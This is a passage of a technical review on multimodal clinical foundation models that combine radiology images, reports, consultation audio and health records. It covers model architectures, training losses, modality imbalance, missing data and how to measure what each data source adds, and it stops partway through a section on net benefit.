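# Multimodal clinical foundation models: how to judge systems that combine radiology images, reports, conversations and health records

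## What these models are and what they are for

A multimodal clinical foundation model is a large AI model that takes in several kinds of patient data, called modalities, such as a scan, a written report and blood results, and uses them together to produce text or a prediction. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "foundation model" as an umbrella term for AI that developers first train on large volumes of unlabelled data and then tune on labelled examples. A foundation model that handles only text is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A vision-language model takes in both images and text and answers in text.

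A hypothetical 67-year-old woman arrives at hospital short of breath. Her doctors have four sources of information, and each contains something the others lack.

- A new chest X-ray. There is hazy shadowing at the base of both lungs. Only the image can reveal a finding that nobody was looking for, such as a small nodule.
- A radiologist's report on an X-ray from fourteen months ago, when her lungs were clear. So the shadowing has appeared since then, which nobody could tell from the new image alone.
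- A recording of today's consultation. She has slept propped on three pillows for two weeks, and she stops for breath in the middle of sentences. A typed transcript would keep the pillows and probably lose the pauses.
- Laboratory and drug entries in her electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on her, which holds coded entries (diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values) and free-text notes. Her blood has a raised level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases. Her prescription for a water tablet ran out a month ago, and she did not think to mention it.

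Together these point to heart failure, with fluid backing up into the lungs. Testers would judge a model that gave this answer against a reference standard, which is whatever they have agreed to count as the truth, such as a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a panel's reading. For her, it might be an ultrasound scan of the heart the next morning.

### The case for joining the sources

Proponents point out that clinicians already combine many kinds of information. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues describe how clinicians rely on conversation, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging, and record the results in free text and tables. Software that handles only one of these has only part of the information about a patient. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (Tu, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system for reading mammograms. It performed as well as any system of its day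 at breast cancer screening, but it could not use the result of a woman's genetic test or an MRI scan of the same breast, and it could not explain its answer to a doctor who doubted it.

Context also changes what a finding means. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* that breathlessness with weight gain and trouble breathing when lying flat calls for a different kind of consultation from three days of breathlessness with cough and fever. The first case is close to that of the invented patient. If the 67-year-old had the cough and fever instead of needing three pillows to sleep, a doctor would probably read the same shadowing on the X-ray as pneumonia rather than heart failure, and prescribe antibiotics rather than a drug to clear the fluid.

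The most persuasive argument for combining these sources seems to be that an accurate history can improve the reading of an image. But a false or outdated history can make the reading worse. A doctor who notices that the history and the image disagree can go back and ask. Testing would have to show whether a model does anything comparable, and how much each added source helps.

The remaining argument for these models is that one could replace many separate tools. *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually built medical AI at the time. To make a pneumonia detector, they collected chest X-rays, had experts label each one positive or negative, and trained a model on them. The model could not write the rest of the radiology report, and it often needed retraining when the hospital's scanners or patients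 changed. The US Food and Drug Administration had by then approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks. A single model that could take on a new task from a plain-English description would spare hospitals much of the need for separate tools and retraining.

Moor and colleagues acknowledge that general models are harder to validate than narrow tools. A tester can check a narrow tool against the one use its maker declared, but users will invent new tasks for a general model on the spot, so nobody can list its failure modes in advance. One large validation job with no obvious end therefore replaces many small ones. Individual answers are also harder to check. One pathologist can verify a reading of one slide, but a treatment recommendation that draws on slides, scans and the literature may need a panel of specialists. Any fault in the shared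 model also passes into every application built on it.

A system can combine images, reports, conversations and health records without using one model for everything. Tu and colleagues built a single model, but they also list alternatives. A language model could use specialist tools, or developers could connect existing encoders (the components that turn an image or other input into numbers) with small added layers.

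### From generalist medical AI to Med-PaLM M

The phrase "generalist medical AI" comes from an April 2023 article in *Nature* by Moor and colleagues. They proposed models with three abilities that earlier ones lacked, but did not present a working system. Users could specify a task in ordinary language, such as asking how thick the gallbladder wall is on an ultrasound image. The model could accept and produce any mix of modalities, whereas earlier multimodal models needed the same fixed set every time. It would also represent medical knowledge explicitly, for instance as a graph of linked concepts, so that it could reason about unfamiliar cases and explain its conclusions. To mix modalities, they proposed splitting every kind of data into small units called tokens and feeding the combined sequence to one network.

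Google's Med-PaLM M followed within months. Tu and colleagues started from PaLM-E, a model for robots that already handled text and images, and trained it further on MultiMedBench, a collection of 14 tasks from 12 public datasets with over a million examples. The tasks included answering medical exam questions and questions about pathology slides, classifying skin lesions and mammograms, writing chest X-ray reports, and finding variants in DNA sequences, which they recast as an image classification problem. One set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) handled all 14 tasks. Tu and colleagues made the model in three sizes, with 12, 84 and 562 billion parameters, and reported that it beat the best earlier specialist systems on 5 of the 12 tasks where a comparison was possible. That count uses whichever size did best on each task, so it somewhat overstates the case for a single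 model that does everything.

The best-known result concerns chest X-ray reports. For each of 246 stored X-rays, clinicians ranked the radiologist's original report alongside one from each of the model's three sizes. They preferred the 84-billion-parameter model's report to the radiologist's in 40.5% of cases, compared with 34.05% for the smallest model and 32.00% for the largest.

A preference of 40.5% means that clinicians usually preferred the radiologist's report. They ranked it best of the four in 37.14% of cases, against 25.78% for the strongest version of the model. Four clinicians did the ranking, but only one rated each case, as *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology* (2023) points out, so the study could not measure agreement between readers. Preferences also don't measure errors, which Tu and colleagues counted separately.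 They found an average of 0.25 clinically significant errors per report from the 84-billion-parameter model, which they call comparable to the rate for human radiologists in an earlier study of the same dataset. The result was striking for 2023 but is now historical, since the model was built on a language model from 2022 and tested on old films.

Med-PaLM M also met only part of the 2023 proposal. It covered many modalities across its tasks, but each task came from its own dataset, typically an image with a short piece of text. No task required it to diagnose a patient from an X-ray, a consultation and laboratory results together. The word "multimodal" is used both for models that handle different kinds of data in separate tasks and for models that combine them to assess one patient.

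Research moved quickly towards models that read images. *From large language models to multimodal AI* (Buess, Keicher and colleagues, 2025) reviews 145 papers, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and describes a marked shift away from text-only systems. *Multimodal AI in Healthcare* (Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal, 2026) tabulates about 35 medical models up to 2026 and sorts their uses into classification, outlining structures in an image, report generation and question answering. These are mostly image tasks, and hospitals want models that can do more.

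### The four jobs

Moor and colleagues listed six uses for a generalist model. Two of them, help during surgery and protein design, are outside the scope of this report. Developers are now attempting the other four.

The first use is drafting radiology reports. The model receives the new X-ray, and ideally the older report and the reason for the request, and writes a draft that a radiologist corrects and signs. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts reports from images, earlier studies and clinical context. According to its survey of the field, which includes openly released models such as Google's MedGemma, most of the work still focuses on chest X-rays and single-modality models. The developer is describing its own product and places it in the most advanced tier, so the survey is more useful than the ranking.

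Writing notes from conversations is the job closest to routine use. An ambient scribe records the consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor checks. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues report that a growing number of these tools are in daily clinical use, though they are generally limited to sound and text. (One of the review's authors works for a company that makes them.) For the 67-year-old, such a scribe could record the three pillows but would have no access to the X-ray. Moor and colleagues had wanted a note-taking model that also interprets speech in light of the diagnosis list, vital signs and earlier discharge reports.

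Forecasting from the record treats a patient's file as a sequence of timestamped events. A model learns to predict the next entries from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. A hospital can use these predictions to estimate, for example, the chance that the 67-year-old will be back within a month. *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026), for example, adds other kinds of data to such a model. "Autoregressive" refers to this step-by-step prediction.

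Researchers usually score forecasts by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. At 0.8, the model ranks the two patients correctly four times out of five. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model could rank every patient correctly and still estimate a 60% risk where the true risk is 10%.

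The fourth job is consulting with patients directly. Most of the prominent work comes from Google's AMIE project and related projects. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that consults by typed chat. It keeps a running profile of the patient and a private list of possible diagnoses, looks for gaps, and requests a skin photograph or a heart tracing when one would help. In May 2026, Shah and colleagues moved to live sound and video, with one component talking to the patient while another plans the consultation. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third component that monitors the video and audio for clinical signs, such as a dry cough early in the call, and records them.

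In Nagda and colleagues' test, assessors gave the video system 83% of the available points on checklists written for each case, compared with 75% for the same system using typed chat and 68% for primary care physicians. Video helped mostly with observing and examining, and the system's diagnoses were about as accurate with typed chat. All three evaluations were patient-actor studies, in which people play patients from scripts and examiners score the consultation. Nagda and colleagues write that their system is not ready for real-world clinical use.

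### Whether any system takes all four kinds of data

Searches of arXiv, the main preprint server for AI, found no published system that takes in all four of scans, written reports, recorded conversations and coded records and has been tested as a whole. Such a system may still exist, since a company could have built one without publishing a paper.

The chat system that Saab and colleagues built comes close. It takes in images, clinical documents and typed conversation, but not sound or coded records. The benchmark *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It matched real photographs of skin conditions to synthetic health records that included drugs, allergies and laboratory results. A language model then played the patient in a typed chat and shared the photograph, while the model under test played the health assistant.

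The study ran 1,240 such conversations with eight general-purpose models. A jury of two language models, calibrated against clinicians, scored safety, accuracy and the handling of uncertainty from 1 to 5, and the best model averaged 3.61. In a further test with four of the models, withholding the record lowered the safety score by 0.23 on average, and withholding the photograph lowered it by 0.18, so both contributed to the score. But the conversations included no sound or radiology, and the photograph and the record always came from different people.

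| Work | Images | Written documents | Conversation | Coded record | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | X-rays, mammograms, skin and pathology images | Reports, exam questions | None | None | Stored datasets |
| Saab and colleagues | Skin photographs, heart tracings | PDFs of clinical documents | Typed | None | 105 scenarios with patient actors |
| Nagda and colleagues | Live video of the patient, no scans | None described | Live speech | None described | 100 scenarios with patient actors |
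| Xenochristou and colleagues | Skin photographs | None | Typed | Synthetic | Simulated patients |

Prediction models are even narrower. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) audited 177 studies that compared a multimodal model with a single-source one. The median model used two sources. Most used imaging, structured clinical data or both, and fewer than one in ten used free text. None of the studies included a prospective evaluation, in which the model makes predictions as patients arrive for care.

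*MedPMC* (2026) attributes the shortage of capable medical models partly to the lack of large, shareable multimodal datasets. These are hard to build, it argues, because real records are scattered across devices and health systems, privacy and licensing rules restrict them, and expert labelling is expensive. Multimodal data from consultations are especially scarce. Most medical dialogue benchmarks contain only text, according to *MedRealMM* (2026), which draws on real Chinese online consultations and keeps the pictures that patients uploaded.

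Moor and colleagues suggested that a developer could get round the problem by training on one dataset that pairs health records with MRI scans and another that pairs health records with genetic data, without needing a dataset that holds all three. That may work for training, but a test of the whole system still needs patients like the 67-year-old, for whom all four sources exist, and a reference standard for each of them.

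## How images, text, sound and coded records enter one model

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software called a tokenizer splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up one vector for each. The old report on the 67-year-old's lungs can enter the model this way. Her new X-ray, the recording of the consultation and her blood results need other components to turn them into vectors of the same length. Each conversion drops some information that later parts of the model cannot restore.

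### From X-ray to vectors

MedGemma, a family of medical vision-language models that Google released openly in July 2025, is a well-documented example. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. MedGemma first resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels. On a film 43 cm across, one pixel then covers about half a millimetre, so a 5 mm nodule spans about ten pixels. It performed reasonably well on many tasks at half that resolution, where the nodule would span about five pixels, but a result over many tasks could hide worse performance on small findings.

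An image encoder then divides the picture into small squares called patches. Squares 14 pixels wide, for instance, would give 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patches around it. A projector, often a single matrix multiplication, converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. In CXR-LLaVA, a chest X-ray model that Razzaq and colleagues give as an example, the projector turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096. The language model then processes the converted vectors in the same sequence as words.

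CT needs extra preparation, because a slice records a wider range of densities than an ordinary picture can show. MedGemma's developers made three versions of each slice, one for bone and lung, one for soft tissue and one for brain, and stored them as the red, green and blue channels of one image.

A full CT scan is a stack of slices, and many models take only a sample of them, which loses part of the three-dimensional structure. *ClinFusion* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) added an encoder that processes the whole volume. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.2 on multiple-choice questions about CT and MRI volumes, compared with 65.7 for the best earlier medical model of similar size. The two models also differ in other ways, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap.

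### How the image encoder learns

Contrastive training needs no expert labels, only pairs of images and reports, which hospitals already hold by the million. As Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, explain, one encoder turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the report. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The usual loss, meaning the number that training tries to reduce, is called InfoNCE:

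$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of image-report pairs in a training batch, and $i$ and $j$ index the pairs. The similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and report $j$ runs from −1 to 1, and $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of an image to its own report. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that sets how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The first fraction is the share an image's own report gets among all reports in the batch, and the second is the share a report's own image gets among all images.

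In a batch of four with $\tau = 0.1$, if an X-ray has a similarity of 0.8 with its own report and 0.3 with the other three, its own report gets 98% of the total and the first term contributes a loss of 0.02. If one of the other reports also says "normal chest" and scores 0.8, the share falls to 50% and the loss rises to 0.70, so training pushes the X-ray away from a correct description. Razzaq and colleagues describe this false-negative problem and how MedCLIP, a contrastive model, addresses it by using a medical vocabulary to give partial credit to pairs that mean the same thing.

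MedGemma's encoder comes from the SigLIP family, which uses a related loss that classifies each image-report pair separately as a match or mismatch. Two patients with identical reports cause problems for this loss too. Any loss of this type can teach the encoder only what reports mention, so the encoder gets little training signal to represent a minor finding that radiologists rarely wrote down.

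### How the language model learns to use the image

Contrastive encoders can match an X-ray to a report, but they can't write one. That takes a language model and the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},v)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the text the model should produce, and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. $v$ stands for the image vectors and anything else in the input, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. $p_\theta(x_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given everything before it. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and 0.01 adds 4.6.

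Every token has equal weight in this loss. The "no" in "no pleural effusion" is one token among dozens, but getting it wrong reverses the finding. A model can therefore reach a low loss by writing fluent, typical reports while making errors that matter to a patient.

Developers usually train these models in stages. Razzaq and colleagues describe an early medical assistant, LLaVA-Med. Its developers first trained only the projector, leaving the image encoder and language model unchanged, and then trained the projector and language model together on example dialogues written by GPT-4. The whole adaptation took less than 15 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, which helps explain why so many groups have built models of this type.

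### MedGemma and what medical training added

MedGemma has two versions that accept images, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, and a text-only version with 27 billion. Both image versions use the same 400-million-parameter encoder, MedSigLIP. Google built MedGemma from its general-purpose Gemma 3 models, so comparing it with Gemma 3 gives an estimate of what the medical training added.

Sellergren and colleagues did that training in three stages. They first tuned the encoder on millions of medical image-text pairs mixed into its original general data, giving the medical material a weight of only 2%. They then retrained the language model to work with the new encoder, with medical images at about 12%. Finally, they trained it on medical questions answered by a larger model, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on medical images. They kept the medical shares low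 to preserve general abilities, and scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly. The medical data covered X-rays, CT and MRI slices, skin and eye photographs, and about 32.5 million small regions of pathology slides paired with text.

"Held-out" has two meanings in the results. For some tests, the developers trained the model on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. On one such dataset, of retinal photographs, the 4B model's accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 14.4% for Gemma 3. The more informative tests used datasets that were not used in medical training at all. The chest X-ray scores below are macro F1 scores out of 100. Macro F1 combines missed findings and false alarms into one score for each condition, then averages those scores.

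| Test on unseen datasets | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, five chest findings (F1) | 48.1 | 32.6 | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ChestX-ray14, three chest findings (F1) | 50.1 | 32.0 | 45.3 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| MedXpertQA, hard questions with images (% correct) | 24.4 | 22.3 | 33.0 | 29.8 | 58.9 |

Medical training clearly helped the models recognise findings on X-rays, enough for a small model to beat a much larger general one. Model size made little difference on these tasks. Medical training helped far less with hard questions that need reasoning, where the large model stayed well ahead. The comparison only includes general models up to mid-2025, which are now more than a year old, so MedGemma may no longer beat current ones at reading X-rays.

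An F1 near 50 also means that the model made many errors on the findings tested. The models could seldom locate what they named. On a test of drawing boxes around anatomical structures, the average overlap with the correct box was 0.16 for the 27B model and 0.03 for the 4B model, where 1 is perfect.

Sellergren and colleagues present MedGemma as a starting point for developers rather than a finished product. They tuned the 4B versions of MedGemma and Gemma 3 on three new image tasks, and MedGemma's advantage was largest when they used only a tenth of the training data. This is probably the strongest practical reason to use the model, since a hospital may have only a few hundred labelled examples. The published version handles only two-dimensional images. In January 2026, Google launched MedGemma 1.5, which has broader support for high-dimensional imaging (Google, 2026).

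### Coded records as a sequence of events

A developer can write a coded record out as text and give it to an ordinary language model. Sellergren and colleagues tried this with synthetic outpatient records, and further training on them helped most with questions that connect several entries. Alternatively, the developer can give each event its own tokens and train a model only on those tokens.

The largest models of this second type come from Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals and maintains Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records on more than 300 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on the records of 118 million of those patients. Epic first called this series Comet and now calls it Curiosity-0226. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and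 colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which has 4.3 billion parameters and uses a dataset of 191 million patients, including children. In the newer scheme, part of the 67-year-old's record would look roughly like this.

| What happened | What enters the sequence |
|---|---|
| Her record begins | Tokens for sex, race, age at the start and the five-year period in which it starts |
| A doctor orders furosemide, a water tablet | Three tokens for the drug's code (C03, CA, 01), then one each for route and form, dose, and frequency and quantity |
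| Months pass | One or more tokens for the length of the gap |
| She arrives at the emergency department | Tokens for the type of visit, the department and her complaint |
| A nurse takes blood for BNP | A token that names the test, with no value |
| The result comes back | The test's token again, and a token for the range in which the value falls |

The blood test shows why such choices matter. The first version divided the results of each test into ten equal groups, so everyone in the top tenth got the same token, whether their BNP was high or extremely high. The newer version uses 30 ranges, with finer steps at the extremes. The first version also placed a result at the moment when the nurse took the sample, hours or days before anyone could have known it. A careless evaluation could have let the model "predict" a diagnosis from a result that did not yet exist. The newer version records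 the collection and the result separately.

Much of her story is still missing. No event marks the day her tablets ran out, so the model could only infer it from the quantity ordered and the time since then. A procedure code shows that she had an X-ray but not what was on it. Neither version uses clinical notes or images.

Training uses the next-token loss above, with events in place of words. To make a forecast, the model generates many continuations of a patient's record, and the software counts how many contain the outcome. If 12 of 80 simulated timelines include another admission within 30 days, the estimated risk is 15%. This lets one model answer many questions without separate training, but the estimates are coarse. To predict new diseases over two years, both teams ran 60 simulations per patient, so the smallest nonzero risk the model could estimate was 1.7%. In Waxler and colleagues'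 test, each of those diseases occurred in fewer than 1.5% of patients.

On 10,000 adult discharges, the newer model predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.772 for its predecessor and 0.719 for a model Epic trained for that task alone. Errors in predicted laboratory values fell by 18% to 46%. For new diagnoses such as heart failure, the two generations performed about equally well. Task-specific models were sometimes better. Waxler and colleagues' largest model had a higher AUROC than the task-specific models on only one of six new-disease tasks, though it did better on all six by a measure more suited to rare outcomes.

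The test patients were new to the models but came from the same hospital network as the training data, so this was not external validation, which requires patients from a different hospital or population. The software also discarded simulations that ran out of space before the end of the forecast period. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that this happens more often with crowded records, which tend to belong to the sickest patients. They call for prospective studies and local checks before routine clinical use.

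### Sound

The simplest way to include the consultation is to transcribe it and treat the transcript as text. Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation* presents MedASR, a medical speech-to-text model, alongside MedGemma 1.5. A doctor can read a transcript and correct it, and any language model can use it. But a misheard drug name carries over into every later step, and the transcript leaves out the 67-year-old's pauses for breath.

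Direct encoding works much as it does for images. Software converts the recording into a chart of pitch and loudness over time, cuts the chart into short slices, and passes them through an encoder and a projector. This can preserve breathlessness, a cough or a hesitant answer, but it makes the input longer. Ten minutes of speech is perhaps 2,000 tokens as text, while an encoder that produced 25 vectors a second would turn it into 15,000 vectors. Direct encoding also leaves no transcript to check when the answer is wrong. Tests on real consultations, covered in a later section, are needed to show which route produces better notes.

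### Separate models, one joint model, or a model with tools

The most conservative design, called late fusion, trains a separate model on each source and combines their outputs, for instance by averaging the predicted risks. Hooman, Larson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* that this shows how much each source contributed but not how the sources affect each other. A simple sum of scores gives shadowing on the X-ray the same weight whether the patient's BNP is high or normal, which a doctor wouldn't do. But late fusion does let a hospital test, update or switch off each part separately.

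A jointly trained model can learn that a high BNP changes the meaning of the shadowing, but its internal vectors mix the sources together, so it is hard to tell whether the image mattered. Hooman and colleagues propose a compromise for laboratory data, notes and chest X-rays. Their model keeps ten separate routes to the answer: one for each source, six for one source interpreted in light of another, and one for all three. Each route gets a weight that a reviewer can inspect. The weights show how the model combines the routes, but a clinician would still have to judge whether relying on a particular route makes medical sense.

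In the remaining design, a language model calls specialist tools, such as programs that outline organs or classify a disease, and reasons over their output. Yuan and colleagues added such tools to ClinFusion because, they write, dedicated models remain superior on some specialised visual tasks. A hospital can also keep a tool it has already validated. But the language model receives only the tool's output, and a program that measures heart size will not report a nodule. The language model must also choose the right tool and follow a long set of instructions, and Sellergren and colleagues found that the 4B MedGemma had difficulty following instructions even in simulated text consultations.

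For a narrow prediction task, late fusion seems the sensible starting point, and a joint model should have to outperform it. Joint training has more to offer when the meaning of one source depends on another, as with this patient, provided the model has learned to use both.

### Why joint training leans on the easiest input

Often it has not. Suppose a model adds a text score and an image score, and converts the total $z$ into a probability $p$ of heart failure. Training adjusts the image encoder's weights $\theta_{\text{img}}$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss $L$, which says how a small change in each weight would change the loss:

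$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{img}}} = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial z_{\text{img}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{img}}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the patient has heart failure and 0 if not, and $z_{\text{img}}$ is the image score. The first factor, $p - y$, is the error of the whole model, which the text pathway can shrink without help from the image pathway. The second factor depends on the image pathway. The numbers below are for a patient who has heart failure and whose image score is still zero.

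| Text score | Probability of heart failure | Error ($p - y$) | Image update, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1% |

The model usually learns faster from text than from images because a phrase such as "known heart failure" is easier to learn from than faint shadowing. Once the text score reaches 3, the image encoder learns at about a tenth of its original speed, even though it has learned nothing yet. The model's overall accuracy looks excellent, but if the note is then missing, the probability drops back to 0.50.

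The image pathway still gets some training signal from patients whose notes don't settle the diagnosis, because the model's errors on these cases remain large. If text brings 95 cases in 100 to the level in the third row and leaves the other five at 0.50, those five supply about a third of the remaining error. The image pathway should therefore learn more from a training set with many such cases than from one in which the notes reveal the diagnosis.

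*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) derives this argument for models that combine sound and video. In its experiments, a joint model classified events better than its unimodal comparators, the models that used only sound or only video. Yet the sound and video encoders inside the joint model were each worse than encoders trained alone. So a joint model can beat its unimodal comparators and still fail to use much of the information in its inputs. The paper's remedy slows learning in whichever encoder is ahead.

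*Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (Vo, Fayek and Nguyen, 2026) instead speeds up learning in the weaker encoder. It attaches a small test classifier to each encoder to measure how much that encoder's vectors reveal alone, and multiplies the weaker encoder's gradient by up to two. On a task of recognising emotions in video clips, combining this with Peng and colleagues' method gave 71.5% accuracy, against 61.6% for ordinary joint training. In the heart failure example, though, doubling the update in the third row would still leave it below a fifth of its starting size.

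These remedies can also lower accuracy. On one video benchmark, Peng and colleagues' method scored 1.8 points below ordinary joint training. In Vo and colleagues' only medical test, outlining brain tumours from four types of MRI image, their method beat the best rival by 0.28 points, which is within the variation between training runs. *MOSAIC* (2026) notes that researchers have tested such methods largely on audio-visual data. There is little evidence yet that they help a model combine X-rays with clinical text.

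Training an encoder better does not guarantee that the finished model will use its output. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) argues that balancing methods do not correct a model's dependence on one source when the model is in use. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites theoretical work in which an early phase of learning from one source leaves a lasting bias that gradient adjustments can't fully remove.

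Vision-language models such as MedGemma differ from these classifiers because their image encoders have already learned from contrastive training. But the next-token loss has the same error term, and a language model can predict much of a report from typical wording alone, so training is still likely to push the model towards relying on text. Testers have directly measured how often finished models follow the text when it conflicts with the image, and a later section gives the results.

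### Training for missing inputs

Most patients won't have data from every source. The crudest solution is to fill the gaps with zeros, which is easy to build. But *GLR-MM* (2026) notes that zeros don't estimate the missing information, and that a model may treat them as real but unusual measurements.

A learned placeholder avoids that confusion. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) gives the formula:

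$$h_{i,k} = M_{i,k}\,\text{Encoder}_i(x_{i,k}) + (1 - M_{i,k})\,t_i$$

For patient $k$ and source $i$, $x_{i,k}$ is the raw data and $h_{i,k}$ is the vector passed forward. $M_{i,k}$ is 1 if the source is present and 0 if it is missing. During training, the model learns one placeholder vector $t_i$ for each source. If the 67-year-old had no X-ray, the model would receive the X-ray placeholder, which is the same for every patient without an X-ray.

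The same work also hides each source at random during training, with a probability of 15%, a method called modality dropout. The model therefore trains on cases where each source is missing, including some where the image pathway can't rely on text. But with four sources and independent dropout at that rate, only 52% of complete patient records would reach the model intact, so it trains less on complete data. *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026) removes at most one source at a time, according to the gap expected in use, and selects the final model for that situation. This works only if the developer has predicted the gap correctly.

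Developers can also handle a missing source when the model is in use. Hooman and colleagues switch off every route that involves the missing source and redistribute its weight among the remaining routes, with no retraining. This takes little compute and lets a tester measure how far performance falls without that source, but it can't improve a route that joint training left weak.

The most ambitious option is to estimate the missing source's vector. *GLR-MM* does this for chest X-rays and health records, using the patient's other data and data from similar patients. It needs complete records to learn from, and it adds a second model that can be wrong. For the 67-year-old, it might correctly estimate the vector of a congested chest, because congestion is common in patients with her blood results, but it could not detect a nodule that only the X-ray would have revealed.

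All the methods that train on random gaps share a weakness, because gaps in hospital records are rarely random. For example, doctors don't order X-rays for patients they aren't worried about. *GLR-MM* acknowledges that its random removal does not reproduce every clinical workflow. A model trained on one hospital's real gaps could learn that a missing X-ray means a healthier patient, which may improve its forecasts there. But it would make them less accurate at a hospital where the scanner is broken or where everyone gets an X-ray on arrival.

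## Measuring what each added kind of data contributes

A joint model can outperform every single-source model and still leave much of its input unused, so its overall score doesn't show how much each source contributes. To measure this, a tester trains a separate model on each source, runs all the models on the same patients, and subtracts the best single-source score from the joint model's score. The tester then estimates the uncertainty in that difference and repeats the comparison at another hospital. If the gain holds there, the tester still has to check whether it leads to better decisions.

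### The gain depends on the comparator

Suppose a hospital wants to identify heart failure in patients who arrive short of breath, as the 67-year-old did. It has their chest X-rays and coded clinical data, such as BNP results and prescriptions. The AUROCs below are invented.

| Model | AUROC | Gain of the combined model over it |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Clinical data only | 0.84 | 0.03 |
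| Both | 0.87 | |

A developer who trains only the X-ray model as a comparator can truthfully report a gain of 0.09, which is what the clinical data add to the X-ray. A hospital that already holds the clinical data and is deciding whether to pay for image analysis needs to know what the X-ray adds to those data, which is only 0.03.

With three or more sources, single-source models are no longer enough. To learn what the notes add to X-rays and blood tests together, the tester also needs a model that uses only those two.

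A tempting shortcut is to skip the separate models and blank out one source in the finished joint model. Feng, who audited 177 studies of multimodal prediction, does not accept this as a substitute. As the previous section explained, joint training can leave the image pathway weak. Such a model performs badly on X-rays alone, even where a model trained only on X-rays would do well, so the shortcut makes the combination look better than it is. Withholding a source is still a reasonable way to check whether a finished model relies on it, which is how the IMCBench study used it. (The procedure also assumes that the test cases need the image in the first place, and some benchmarks for vision-language models contain many that don't.)

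Each single-source model used for comparison should also be a strong predictor. In *Labrador*, Bellamy, Kumar and colleagues (2025) pretrained two transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 100 million laboratory results. Both mastered the pretraining task, but neither consistently predicted patients' outcomes better than XGBoost, an established method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. A laboratory-only comparator made by cutting down a developer's new network may therefore be weak.

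### Uncertainty and other hospitals

A gain of 0.03 can easily be due to chance, so testers usually check it with a bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. They score both models on that sample, record the difference, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences gives an interval for the gain. Computing a separate interval for each model is not a substitute, because both models are tested on the same patients and tend to do worse on the same ones.

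With a test set of 150 patients, 50 of them with heart failure, the interval for the hypothetical gain in AUROC is about −0.03 to 0.09. This rough calculation assumes a correlation of 0.6 between the two AUROC estimates. The X-ray might therefore add a lot or make the predictions slightly worse. The hospital would need roughly 700 patients for the interval to exclude zero.

At a second hospital, the tester has to rerun the comparators as well as the combined model. Different X-ray machines might make the images less useful to the combined model and erase the gain. If doctors there seldom order BNP, the clinical model would be weaker and the X-ray might add more than 0.03. If the tester knew only that the combined model had an AUROC of 0.87 at the new site, they could not tell which had happened.

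### Whether better predictions would improve decisions

AUROC has no connection to any particular decision. Net benefit does. It counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for the ones it flags wrongly:

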